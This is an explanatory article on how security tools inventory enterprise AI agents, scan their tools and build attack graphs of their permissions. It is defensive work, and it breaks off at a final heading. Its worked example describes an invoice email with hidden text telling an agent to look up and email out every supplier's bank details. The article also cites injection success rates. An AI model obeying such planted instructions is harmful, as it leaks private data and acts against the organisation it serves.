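# Mapping and scanning deployed AI agents for security risks

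## What is an agent estate, and what can go wrong in it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file or sending an email. An agent estate is all the agents an organisation runs, together with their tools, identities, permissions and data connections. Two kinds of security software examine agent estates. One lists the agents, draws them as a graph and searches it for attack paths, which are sequences of steps, each made possible by the one before, that lead from something an attacker controls to something worth protecting. The other scans individual tools, and the packages that supply them, for flaws. Both take most of their methods from network security. Agents add a difficulty that networks did not have, because a language model may follow instructions in text that its owner only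 wanted it to read.

### One agent at work

Suppose a company's accounts department has an agent for supplier invoices. A clerk asks it to check the morning's invoices against the purchase orders and write to any supplier whose figures don't match. The program around the model sends the model a single text containing the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request, and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and parameters. The model also responds in text. When the response is a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for "invoice", the program runs the tool, adds the result to the original text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a reply to the clerk instead of another tool call.

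Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The invoice agent might use one server for mail and another, from a different maker, for the finance database. The protocol defines how an agent calls a tool, but *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it leaves most of the security to whoever wrote the server, who must check inputs, limit what a tool can do and establish who is calling. The agent may also have a skill, an installable package of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that tells it how to do a task. The invoice agent's skill would be the department's procedure for disputed invoices.

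The mail server needs a credential to open the mailbox. A credential is a password or token that proves an identity to the mail system, and the permissions belong to that identity. The account whose permissions apply when the agent acts, called the acts-as identity, may not be the clerk's. If the developer connected the finance database through an administrator's account, a clerk who is allowed to see only her own suppliers can get every supplier's bank details by asking the agent, even though no code has failed.

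An estate holds many such arrangements, and some never had a security specialist's attention. Microsoft, describing the agent features of its Defender security product, notes that teams can easily create agents without fully understanding the security implications. Some agents direct others, and an attacker who takes over one of these gains some control over every agent it directs.

### Instructions hidden in the data

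One of the morning's emails comes from an attacker. It contains a plausible invoice and, in white text on a white background, a request to look up all suppliers' bank details and email them to an outside address. If the agent complies, the attacker has succeeded with a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in untrusted text that it should treat only as data. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, although it harms the developers' own users.

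The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database engine never interprets it as one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have such a fix. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the system to approve the candidate. The model does not separate commands from data and only predicts what text comes next. Training it to favour its developer's instructions, or marking untrusted text, makes attacks less likely to work but does not create a boundary between instructions and data. He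 therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the older term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. On this view, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

How often injection works depends heavily on what one tests. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injected content across several model families, found that attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of undefended runs, from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reported that attacks fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 runs against one agent program. In another 21.6%, the hostile text reached the model but the attack made no measurable progress towards its goal, so exposure to hostile text is a poor proxy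 for compromise. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step browser tasks. None of the 140 attempts succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. In coding tasks, hand-written malicious skills succeeded against the same two models at rates of up to 100%. Saban suggests that the models' makers had hardened them for the browser, where most published attacks had taken place, and that the hardening did not carry over to coding tasks.

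Low success rates are less reassuring than they look because an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has a 5.6% chance of success, at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed about 68% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. A message that failed yesterday will probably fail today, but an attacker can change the wording.

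### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule for identifying agents from which injection can steal data. An agent is exposed when it can access private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The invoice agent does all three, and the mail server alone comes close to providing all three capabilities. Besides email, stolen data can leave in the request a tool makes when it fetches a web address or loads an image, or through a link the user clicks. Willison's example of a single product that combines all three is GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues that anybody can file, read private code repositories, and publish proposed changes.

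Vendors have mostly fixed such cases in their own products by blocking the route data could take out. That does not help a customer who connects a mail server from one maker to a database server from another, since neither maker knows of the combination. Graph products are meant to fill this gap, and the three-part test suits them because they can apply it to settings alone, without running a model. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) describes the technique, which searches an agent system's flow graph for unsafe data paths, as still in its early stages. Microsoft's Defender also flags agents as prone to injection based on their configuration and combinations of tools.

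The rule covers little beyond data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still follow an attacker's instructions to pay a false invoice or delete a year of records. Tools also have ordinary bugs. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviewed 119 records in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and validated 24 as flaws in MCP software as of February 2026. Most were familiar types: command injection, where a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system to run; path traversal, where a crafted file name gives access to files outside the permitted folder; and remote code execution. The count includes only flaws that people had found and disclosed, which are surely a small part of those that exist.

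### Weakness, vulnerability, exposure, risk

A dashboard can show all of this in one column of issues, coloured by severity, but that column may mix at least four different kinds of thing.

If a mail server's attachment tool never checks file names, the missing check is a weakness. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a weakness in one version of its glossary entry *weakness* as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The missing check may cause no harm if only the company's own scripts ever choose the file names. Once an outsider can choose one, it is a vulnerability, which the most common wording in NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines as a weakness that a threat source could exploit.

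The invoice agent's three-part combination is better called an exposure than either of these, because every component works as its maker intended and somebody approved each connection. In August 1999, the CVE editorial board voted to distinguish vulnerabilities from exposures, which include "a capability that behaves as expected, but can be easily compromised". One of the board's examples was finger, a network service designed to give information about a machine's users to anyone who asked. Risk is a separate concept, which NIST's *risk* defines as a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. Two agents with identical settings therefore differ in risk if one can read the payroll and the other only the canteen menu.

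Not everyone separates vulnerabilities from exposures in this way. NIST's glossary collects more than a dozen definitions of vulnerability, one of which calls it a "security exposure". *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, defines the term as any set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The causes can include design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. Under that definition, the invoice agent is vulnerable. The narrower usage is worth keeping because a vulnerability can usually be repaired, while removing an exposure requires its owner to give up something useful.

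### How sure anyone is, and what they looked at

Flaws also differ in how well they have been established. Zha and colleagues use three levels for their MCP scanner, SCAN-MCP. A candidate is a plausible flaw, meaning that the code appears to contain a source (where untrusted or private data enters) and a sink (the operation where that data does harm), with a believable connection between them. A reported finding adds an attack sketched by a language model and an effect that someone could observe, such as a new file or a newly started process. It becomes a confirmed finding when a human analyst runs the attack in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and sees the effect.

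Exposures fit this ladder awkwardly. The settings can prove that the invoice agent reads strangers' mail and can send mail, but a leak triggered by any particular message is only a candidate until someone tests it.

Products and studies also differ in what they observe, and five kinds of work go on under the general name of agent security.

| Activity | What it observes | What it could turn up about the invoice agent |
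|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Records of agents, tools and accounts | The agent exists, and the IT department had no record of it |
| Posture management | Configurations and permissions, continuously | The finance connection uses an administrator's account |
| Scanning | Code, tool descriptions and skill text | The attachment tool does not check file names |
| Attack testing | Behaviour under an attempted attack | Some planted emails make the agent send out bank details |
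| Runtime monitoring | Calls, inputs and outputs in live use | The agent has just written to an unfamiliar address |

The meaning of a survey's headline number depends on what the survey tested. *Exposed by Design* (2026) contrasts its own survey of MCP servers on the public internet with an earlier one. The earlier survey covered 7,973 servers and found that most lacked credentials under OAuth, a common standard for granting access. It looked only at authentication headers and never called a tool, so it could not have found a flaw in how a tool behaves. *Exposed by Design* tested the tools themselves on 414 of the 640 servers it had confirmed, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received entries in GitHub's register of security advisories.

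Monitoring is the last step, once the agent is running. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. David C also recommends watching for failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. Microsoft is less hopeful about detecting data theft, since data leaving through an agent can blend in with the agent's normal traffic.

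### From lists of flaws to attack graphs

People were looking for attack paths long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s an administrator could run a scanner such as SATAN, which checked each machine for known bad conditions. Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, called the result a "laundry list" because it didn't show how the items might be combined in a break-in, or which to fix first. Working at Sandia National Laboratories, they wanted to know which sequences of steps would take a given attacker to a given target, and which of these would be cheapest or most likely to succeed.

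In their graph, each point is a stage of an attack, defined roughly by which machines the attacker has reached and with what privileges. Each line is an action that leads to the next stage, and is assigned a cost or a probability of success. In their worked example, the attacker wants a user's access to machine M, which accepts remote logins from users on machines A and B. The attacker has no physical access to M or A but can start B from a boot disk, so the attack goes through B. A list of M's own faults might not include this path. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik gave the general reason for such work in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*: even well-run networks are vulnerable, and attackers typically get in by combining vulnerabilities.

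*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) made the idea practical for large networks. It addressed a daily problem for administrators, who read bug reports and have to work out which ones matter on their own machines. The program combined scanner results with firewall settings, user accounts and a policy stating who may access what. Once it had the data, it could analyse thousands of machines in seconds. On a real network with hundreds of users, it found a policy violation that the administrators then dealt with.

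BloodHound, which Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder presented at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2016, moved the emphasis from bugs to permissions. The abstract of their talk, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, gives an example in which Bob is an administrator on Steve's computer and Steve is an administrator on Mary's, so Bob in effect controls Mary's computer, whether or not anyone intended it. In *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, Robbins quotes a 2015 remark by John Lambert as background: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." The first version of BloodHound had only three types of node and edge. In *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1*, a podcast from SpecterOps, the company behind the commercial edition, the three creators stressed that the tool created no attack paths and only mapped existing relationships.

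Both lines of work now extend to agents. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to describe which agent takes a user's input, which tools it has and how it passes messages to other agents. They tried this extension on a trip planner and an automatic email responder. In July, SpecterOps (2026) announced an extension of BloodHound that covers Microsoft's agents. According to *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, it connects agents, automated workflows and credentials to the graph of an organisation's other accounts.

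One kind of step in these newer graphs is less reliable than Bob's. A planted email works only on some models and only some of the time, whereas an administrator's right works whenever Bob uses it. Swiler and Phillips had already allowed for a probability on every line. Gandhi and colleagues found no standard catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities, so they started one whose records include the model version and the attack's measured success rate.

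## How does a dashboard find the agents it is meant to watch?

An attack graph is only as complete as the list of agents it is built from. No single method produces a complete list, because different agents leave evidence in different places. If a developer built the invoice agent on a commercial platform, the platform has a record of it. If the clerk installed an agent herself, the evidence is on her laptop. A script that an engineer wrote over a weekend may exist only in a code repository and on a rented server.

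### Records from the platforms

Agents built on commercial platforms are the easiest to list. Microsoft launched Agent 365, a registry that gathers records of these agents, in May 2026. Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it by November, according to Microsoft (2026). An administrator connects a supported platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Salesforce Agentforce, and Agent 365 copies in the records of its agents without any change to the agents' code. Each record gives the agent's origin, owner and tools.

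Security teams can search these records in Defender's AgentsInfo table. Microsoft lists columns for the agent's model, standing instructions, owners, triggers, memory, skills, MCP servers and guardrails, the other agents it connects to, and the permissions it has requested and received. Another column summarises how the agent and its tools authenticate, so an analyst would look there for the acts-as identity. The DeclaredTools and DeclaredDataSources columns hold what somebody configured, which may differ from what the agent has used. The table keeps several snapshots of each agent, so Microsoft tells analysts to select the latest one, since a query that included them all would count the same agent many times.

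This method misses any platform that nobody has connected. Even Copilot Studio, Microsoft's own tool for building agents, needs setup. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, one administrator must turn on discovery in the Defender portal and another must do so in the portal for Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio. Agents outside any official record are harder still to find. The registry announced in Microsoft's *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025) covered agents with a Microsoft identity and agents that administrators chose to register. Microsoft planned to add unregistered "shadow" agents later, but Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) listed shadow discovery in the registry as still in preview.

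### Software on staff computers

Defender runs on many companies' laptops as security software, so it can look for agents there too. According to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026), it recognises supported agents by observing their activity. Supported agents include command-line coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, desktop programs such as ChatGPT Desktop, code editors such as Cursor, and OpenClaw and related agents. Defender records each agent's version, maker and process, the device it runs on, the account it runs under, and the MCP servers in its configuration. It also records whether the agent is set to approve its own actions. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) suggests searching for agents with that setting whose users have privileged access to production systems.

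The number of entries depends on what counts as one agent. Microsoft defines an agent as a combination of user, device and agent type, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop is a single entry. A developer who uses both Claude Code and Cursor on each of two laptops has four entries. The count is therefore a poor guide to the number of configurations to check, since each of those 15 folders could have its own instructions.

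Coverage changed several times during 2026, and descriptions of the product only a few months old are now wrong.

| 2026 | Cloud agents in Defender's inventory | Local agents in Defender's inventory |
|---|---|---|
| April | Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI; Copilot Studio agents listed without posture checks | None |
| June | Prebuilt queries for risky settings, for every agent in Agent 365 | More than 20 types, in preview, without posture checks or alerts |
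| October | No change announced | More than 50 agents and MCP servers, on Windows and macOS, with risk indicators and recommendations |
| November | Posture checks, in preview, for agents on Bedrock, Vertex AI, Google Gemini and Anthropic Claude | More than 60 types |

Not every customer gets the October improvement. According to Digital Matters' reading of Microsoft's documentation, the inventory of local agents needs a Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 licence, while risk levels and recommendations need either Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 on top of Plan 2, so a company with Plan 2 alone gets a list of local agents without posture checks. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), the checks cover cloud agents only on platforms that the customer has connected to Agent 365, and it names only the four in the table. Agents from other connected platforms, such as Salesforce, appear in the registry,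 but a security team may have to query their settings itself. If an agent has no risk level, Defender may not have assessed it.

Defender cannot detect agents on devices the company has not enrolled, such as a contractor's own laptop. It also detects only products on its support list, which leaves out the engineer's weekend script. Another gap is Linux, which developers often run inside Windows through a feature called WSL. Discovery in WSL was still in preview in October, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

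### Configuration files, and the danger of reading them

The security company Snyk offers a scanner called agent-scan that works from configuration files. It checks the places where 13 well-known agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, normally keep their settings and skills. Users can also point it at a particular file. The scanner compiles an inventory of what it finds and then looks for flaws.

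A configuration file specifies how an agent can reach each MCP server, but it doesn't normally list the server's tools. Agent-scan has to connect to the server to find out what they are. This is simple if the server has a web address, but many servers run on the user's own machine and use stdio, in which the agent starts the server as a program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The configuration entry for such a server is a command, and agent-scan has to execute it to get the tool descriptions. In Snyk's demonstration the command runs a Python file called server.py, but it could be anything that the user's account is allowed to run. If the command installs malware, running the scan will install it too.

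The risk depends on where the file came from. If the clerk's agent has used the same file for months, the command has already run many times and the scan adds little danger. If an analyst downloads a stranger's project to check that it is safe, the scan may be the first thing to run the command. Snyk recommends a sandbox for such files. By default, agent-scan displays each command and asks for consent before starting the server. Nobody is there to consent in an automated job, so it needs the option `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers`, which starts every server in the file.

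Scanning cautiously makes the inventory less complete. If the user refuses consent, agent-scan records the refusal and does not retrieve the server's list of tools. It also abandons a connection after ten seconds unless the user changes the limit. Defender shows analysts the command that starts a local server, which confirms that the server is configured but does not show what it can do. Agent-scan sends skills, tool names and tool descriptions to Snyk for analysis, although Snyk says it does not store the contents or results of tool calls.

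### Source code and network traffic

The engineer's script is on no vendor's list, but a search of the company's repositories might find it, even before anyone deploys it. The search can look for a file named mcp.json or a dependency on an MCP package, both of which *Exposed by Design* used to find servers through GitHub. Two earlier studies it cites worked at a large scale without contacting a running server. VIPER-MCP analysed 39,884 GitHub repositories, and Li and Gao examined 67,057 entries in MCP registries. However, code in a repository may never have run, and the deployed version may be older or have different settings. Defender also checks repositories and container images, which are packaged programs ready to deploy, but Microsoft presents this as a way to find flaws in AI software, not as a source for the agent inventory.

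Network traffic can reveal agents for which there is no code or configuration to read, because most agents send text to a model provider over the internet. Microsoft's tool for detecting agents this way, which uses a network service called Global Secure Access, was still in preview in November. Traffic also shows that an agent is running, which a repository cannot do. But a connection to a model provider may come from a person using a chatbot, and an agent whose model runs on the same laptop makes no such connection.

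Encryption limits how much a network monitor can learn. *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (Appel) describes a related Defender feature that inspects traffic for prompt injection. The feature does not support agents that use HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol, or certificate pinning, where a program rejects the substitute certificate that an inspector needs to read its traffic. Those limits apply to blocking attacks, not to the inventory. A discovery tool may need only the traffic's destination, but it faces the same obstacle if it tries to learn which tools an agent called.

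### Scanning the internet

An outsider can look for MCP servers too. *Exposed by Design* gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including public logs of web certificates, code hosts, package registries, MCP directories and search engines that index internet-connected machines. It then sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP session. A server counted as confirmed if it responded with a valid protocol version and a list of its capabilities.

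Four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers, for a total of 640 distinct servers. One of the search engines, Censys, had returned about 21,000 results for MCP services on 1 May, so the study's total was about 3% of that number.

The two figures count different things, so the gap of more than 20,000 between them is not the number of servers the study missed. Censys counted services that its own software had labelled as MCP, while the study counted servers that completed a handshake with an unknown client. Servers that required a login remained candidates and were not counted as confirmed. The study also took at most 500 results from each Censys query, which explains part of the gap. The counts were also made at different times. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later, and at a similar rate few of the servers online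 in May would have lasted until July. *Exposed by Design* treats both figures as lower bounds. Neither includes stdio servers, which outsiders cannot reach and which may be the majority.

The gap means that the study's percentages should not be applied to all 21,000. Of the 414 servers it tested, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. But a server that enforced OAuth from the first message would have refused the handshake and been left out of the test, so the share without OAuth among all internet-facing servers is probably lower.

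For a company checking its own systems, an internet scan is good at finding servers that somebody exposed by accident, but it does not show which agents use them. Ownership can be unclear too, because many developers put servers on shared hosting services, where the address may not include the company's name. A weekly scan could also miss a server that was online for three days.

### Bills of materials for agents

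Discovery can show that an agent exists without revealing much about what it is allowed to do. A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that users can check them for known flaws. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an equivalent for agents that focuses on their authority. Its ten groups of fields cover the agent's identity and owner, its model, its prompts, its tools, its memory and data, the framework that runs it, its autonomy and the approvals it needs, its links to other agents, its logs, and the origin of the document itself. The invoice agent's entry would record that it can send email, whether a human must approve each message, and how much access its database credential gives.

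Dutta and Moharir wrote AgentRiskBOM documents for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT, Cline and OpenHands. All 13 fitted the format, and seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. The format scored 14 out of 16 for coverage, against 1 for ordinary software bills of materials and 1.5 and 2 for two kinds designed for AI models. Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 capabilities being scored, which largely determined the result. On 13 of them, such as approval gates and credential scope, they gave their own format full marks and every other format zero. On the other three, which concern software components, models and training data, their format scored 1 out of 3. The result shows that the older formats were designed for something else, but not that AgentRiskBOM would uncover more problems in practice.

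A second test made 33 changes to the documents, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. The comparison program found and correctly classified all 33. Because the test changed only the documents, it could not show whether anyone would notice if a developer gave a live agent a new tool without updating its entry. Dutta and Moharir accept that the format depends on accurate declarations. They also found that two ways of scoring risk ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46% of the time.

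A bill of materials therefore cannot replace discovery, since somebody has to know about an agent before writing its entry. It is most useful for checking against what discovery finds. If Defender finds an MCP server on a laptop and the agent's entry doesn't mention that server, somebody needs to find out why.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

Two incomplete inventories can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose one inventory finds 300 agents, another finds 200, and 120 appear in both. The first inventory found 120 of the second's 200, or 60%. If it found the same share of the whole estate, its 300 agents are 60% of the total, and the total is 500:

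300 × 200 ÷ 120 = 500

The two lists together contain 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 different agents, which leaves an estimated 120 that neither inventory found.

This works only if agents in the second inventory are no more or less likely than others to be in the first. Suppose the company also has 300 home-made scripts that neither inventory can detect. The true total is then 800, with 420 agents unseen, but the two lists haven't changed, so the formula still gives 500. It estimates only the agents that both methods had some chance of finding. Adding a third product that also can't detect these scripts would not help.

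The estimate can also be too high. A registry of cloud agents and an inventory of laptops cover different places, so few agents will appear in both. If the overlap is 30 instead of 120, the estimate rises from 500 to 2,000. Missed matches also inflate it. If the two products name agents differently and an analyst fails to recognise 20 of the 120 matches, the estimate rises from 500 to 600 and the estimated number of unseen agents from 120 to 200. Defender creates one entry per user, device and agent type, so such mistakes are likely when the other inventory counts configuration files.

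In the July server study, the last two runs confirmed 464 and 296 servers, with 271 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 507. Yet the four runs together confirmed 640, including 151 found only in the first two runs. Those 151 had either gone offline by 21 July or been missed by the later runs. The formula assumes a fixed population, but this one changed. The last two runs also used the same method, so both would miss any server that the method could not detect.

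A company that suspects its inventories miss some kinds of agents can test for this. It can set up a few harmless agents of those kinds, such as a home-made script, a coding agent inside WSL and a server on a shared host, and check which ones the inventories list.

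## What do the points and lines of an agent graph mean?

Once a company has an inventory of its agents, a graph product draws each agent as a point and connects it by lines to people, accounts, tools and data. Products differ in what the points represent. Veza's *Supported Entities*, the documentation for a product that maps access, includes knowledge bases and prompt templates under "AI tools" as well as actions, so a line from the invoice agent to a "tool" could mean that the agent sends email, or only that it consults the department's filing rules. Lines are harder to read than points because the same arrow can mean authority, capability or information flow.

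### Authority, capability and information flow

Lines of authority show who can use whose permissions. For the invoice agent, they show that the clerk may invoke it, the developer may edit it, and it acts as an administrator in the finance database. A line from the agent to the mail server's send function shows a capability, which is a tool the agent can call. A line from the mailbox to the agent shows information flow, so text that somebody put in the mailbox can reach the model.

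BloodHound was built around authority. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* explains that most BloodHound lines are "traversable", which means whoever controls the point at the start can take enough control of the point at the end to use that point's own outgoing lines. For example, someone on the service desk who can reset Bob's password without knowing the old one can log in as Bob and do whatever he can do. Software can chain such lines into long paths because each one passes on control.

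Many permissions do not give control by themselves. In Jamf, a system for managing Apple devices, permission to edit a script is not enough to run code, because a policy must also run the script. SpecterOps' *jamf_ScriptsNonTraversable* therefore marks the line for this permission as non-traversable, and path searches ignore it. SpecterOps' *GH_CanAccess* does the same for a line showing which GitHub repositories a token can access. Some permissions give control only in combination. On a Windows network, an attacker with both GetChanges and GetChangesAll can carry out an attack called DCSync, so BloodHound adds a traversable line when it finds the pair.

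According to SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Graph Theory*, every line in BloodHound runs in one direction, which must match the direction of access or attack. A line runs from a user to a group because members gain the group's privileges, while the group gains nothing from its members. An agent that reads email has access to the mailbox, so the access line runs from agent to mailbox, but an attacker's text travels the other way, from mailbox to agent. If the graph has only the access line, a search that starts from outside senders will not reach the agent.

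Treating information flow as control causes the opposite error. Suppose a payroll agent writes a monthly total into a spreadsheet that the invoice agent reads. If the software treats the line between the two agents as control, everyone who can invoke the payroll agent appears to control the invoice agent and the administrator's account behind it. No instruction can get through if the spreadsheet cell accepts only a number, but if it accepts free text, an instruction might get through and might work. An analyst therefore needs to know what kind of content a flow line carries.

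To show that an attacker could steal data, a graph needs lines in both directions. The attacker's instructions have to reach the agent, and the bank details have to travel from the database through the agent and out by email. A path from "outside sender" to "finance database" shows that the attacker might reach the data, but not whether the data could get out.

### BloodHound's map of Microsoft agents

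The BloodHound extension that SpecterOps announced in July 2026 mostly maps authority. It was in preview at the time, according to SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026). It covers Copilot Studio, Power Automate workflows, part of Microsoft Foundry, and the agent accounts in Entra, Microsoft's identity directory.

The graph's most important line is `AZAgent_ActsAs`, which joins an agent to the identity it uses. Suppose an employee with no access to a sensitive Azure resource is allowed to use a Copilot Studio agent. The agent's maker, who needs the resource for her own work, connected the agent with her own credentials. When the agent sends a request, the service checks the maker's permissions and receives no information about the employee. The resulting path runs from the employee to the agent, the maker's identity, and finally the resource. SpecterOps points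 out that each setting looks reasonable when reviewed alone.

Alternatively, the agent can work "on behalf of" the signed-in user. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes assistive agents of this type, which perform tasks on demand for their user. BloodHound then has no change of identity to draw.

An acts-as path can overstate what the employee gains, because the agent's tools may allow far less than the maker's permissions do. If the agent's only tool looks up one SharePoint list, she cannot use it to reach the maker's Azure resources. Permission to edit the agent is more serious. A co-author may be able to change the agent's instructions or tools while it continues to use the maker's credentials, and so could add a tool that reaches those resources.

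Some agents require no sign-in, so anyone with the link can use them. If such an agent also uses its maker's credentials, it forms what SpecterOps calls an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge. The company may have meant the agent to be public, and the maker may have had good reason to use her own account, but different teams often review the two settings. Microsoft has added administrative controls that restrict anonymous access and maker credentials.

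Entra gives AI agents their own kinds of account, which Datadog Security Labs describes as an extension of Entra's system for ordinary applications. A company creates agent identities from a registration called a blueprint, and each organisation that uses the blueprint has a local account for it, called a blueprint principal. An attacker who takes over a blueprint may be able to log in as every agent identity under it. BloodHound draws these links and joins each agent identity to its existing entry in the Entra graph, so a path can continue into Azure.

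An agent identity also inherits permissions from its blueprint principal. The directory security company Semperis notes that Entra applies these inherited permissions when it issues a token to the agent. An analyst who checks only the permissions assigned directly to the agent identity would miss them. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) found that Microsoft does not allow agents to hold the Global Administrator role but does allow Exchange Administrator and Windows 365 Administrator, the latter of which can manage security groups.

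Workflows can lose the caller's identity. For example, an employee asks an agent for something, the agent starts a Power Automate flow, and that flow starts a child flow with its own stored connections. The employee's identity may then have no effect on whether the final action is allowed. In that case, an administrator couldn't tell from her permissions what she can cause to happen through the agent.

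### Missing lines and false ones

BloodHound draws an acts-as line only after confirming that the agent uses credentials other than the caller's. SpecterOps also omits relationships that it cannot yet collect and validate reliably, and as of July 2026 these omissions were substantial.

| Relationship left out | What the graph could miss |
|---|---|
| Sharing of connections | A colleague who can use the maker's connection without going through the agent |
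| Access from a connection to an identity | The account whose permissions a workflow uses at its last step |
| Run-only access to flows | People who can start a flow but not edit it |
| Foundry agents, their identities, and the connections and roles within projects | Much of what a Foundry agent can reach |
| Agent-to-agent links in Foundry | Attacks that pass from one agent to another |
| Several relationships involving the use of Foundry, as opposed to its administration | People who can use what a project contains without managing it |

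The published list of what the extension covers also includes no line for text that an outsider can get an agent to read. The attacker who emails the invoice agent has no permission to invoke it, so the graph would have no starting point for her path.

Drawing more lines would also introduce errors, for example if they were based only on the vendor's description of each role. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role to manage agent identities and documented it as applying only to objects related to agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) reported that accounts with only this role could take over service principals, the accounts that programs use, outside that scope. A graph based on Microsoft's description would have left out those routes, and an analyst would have had no reason to suspect they were missing.

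An older dispute over one BloodHound line shows why removing false lines can be difficult. In Active Directory, the directory used on Windows networks, objects sit inside containers and normally inherit permissions from them. BloodHound showed this with a Contains line from the container to the object, which created false paths when the object had inheritance turned off. simondotsh (2022) found that deleting the line in those cases removed the false paths but broke real ones, because the same line also represented group policies pushing settings to everything in a container. SpecterOps' documentation now lists Contains in Active Directory as non-traversable.

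Small error rates compound along a path. If each line on a graph has a 90% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a path of five lines has only a 59% chance of being right throughout (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Likewise, if the software records 90% of the real lines, it will record all five lines of a real five-step path only 59% of the time. A graph of confirmed lines is therefore more useful to an administrator who wants to be sure that a repair is worth making than to someone who wants to know whether any path exists.

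One compromise is to draw uncertain lines but keep them out of the search. A program documented on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software packages, can write data for BloodHound with its "possible" lines marked as non-traversable. An analyst can still look at these lines, but they don't generate alerts.

### Defender's three scenarios

Defender combines recorded connections with a judgement about how an agent might behave. Microsoft illustrates this with three scenarios.

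In the first, an agent draws its answers from a store of sensitive data, and outsiders can reach the agent through an API (an interface for other programs) that is open to the internet. Defender draws a path from the API to the agent to the storage container. The API's exposure and the agent's connection to the container are set in the configuration. Whether a caller could get the agent to reveal the data depends on the agent's instructions, filters and model, so the last step of the attack is an inference.

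Another path leads from an exposed API to a coordinator, an agent that directs other agents. The platform can record which agents are connected, but they exchange mostly text. A subordinate agent might ignore a hostile task or lack the tools to carry it out, so an attacker who takes over the coordinator may not control every agent under it.

The remaining scenario is indirect prompt injection, as in the planted invoice email. For this scenario, Microsoft's published examples show recommendations about an agent instead of a path to it. Defender uses the agent's configuration and combination of tools to identify it as especially exposed, and gives it a risk factor. If the agent lacks guardrails, Defender recommends adding them. If the agent also works with little supervision, Defender recommends requiring human approval.

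| Scenario | What the settings record | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | The API is open, and the agent connects to the data store | A caller can make the agent release the data |
| Coordinator agent | The API is open, and the agent directs others | Control of the coordinator extends to the others |
| Indirect prompt injection | The agent's tools, autonomy and guardrails | Hostile content will reach the agent and change what it does |

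The injection rating reflects both what the tools do and how much harm their misuse could cause, so it does not estimate how often an attack would work. An agent could get a high rating mainly because it can delete a database. Because the rating is based on the combination of tools, it also does not identify which mailbox or website an attacker would use. A security team would have to trace the flow of information to find the source before cutting it off.

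### Graphs from source code

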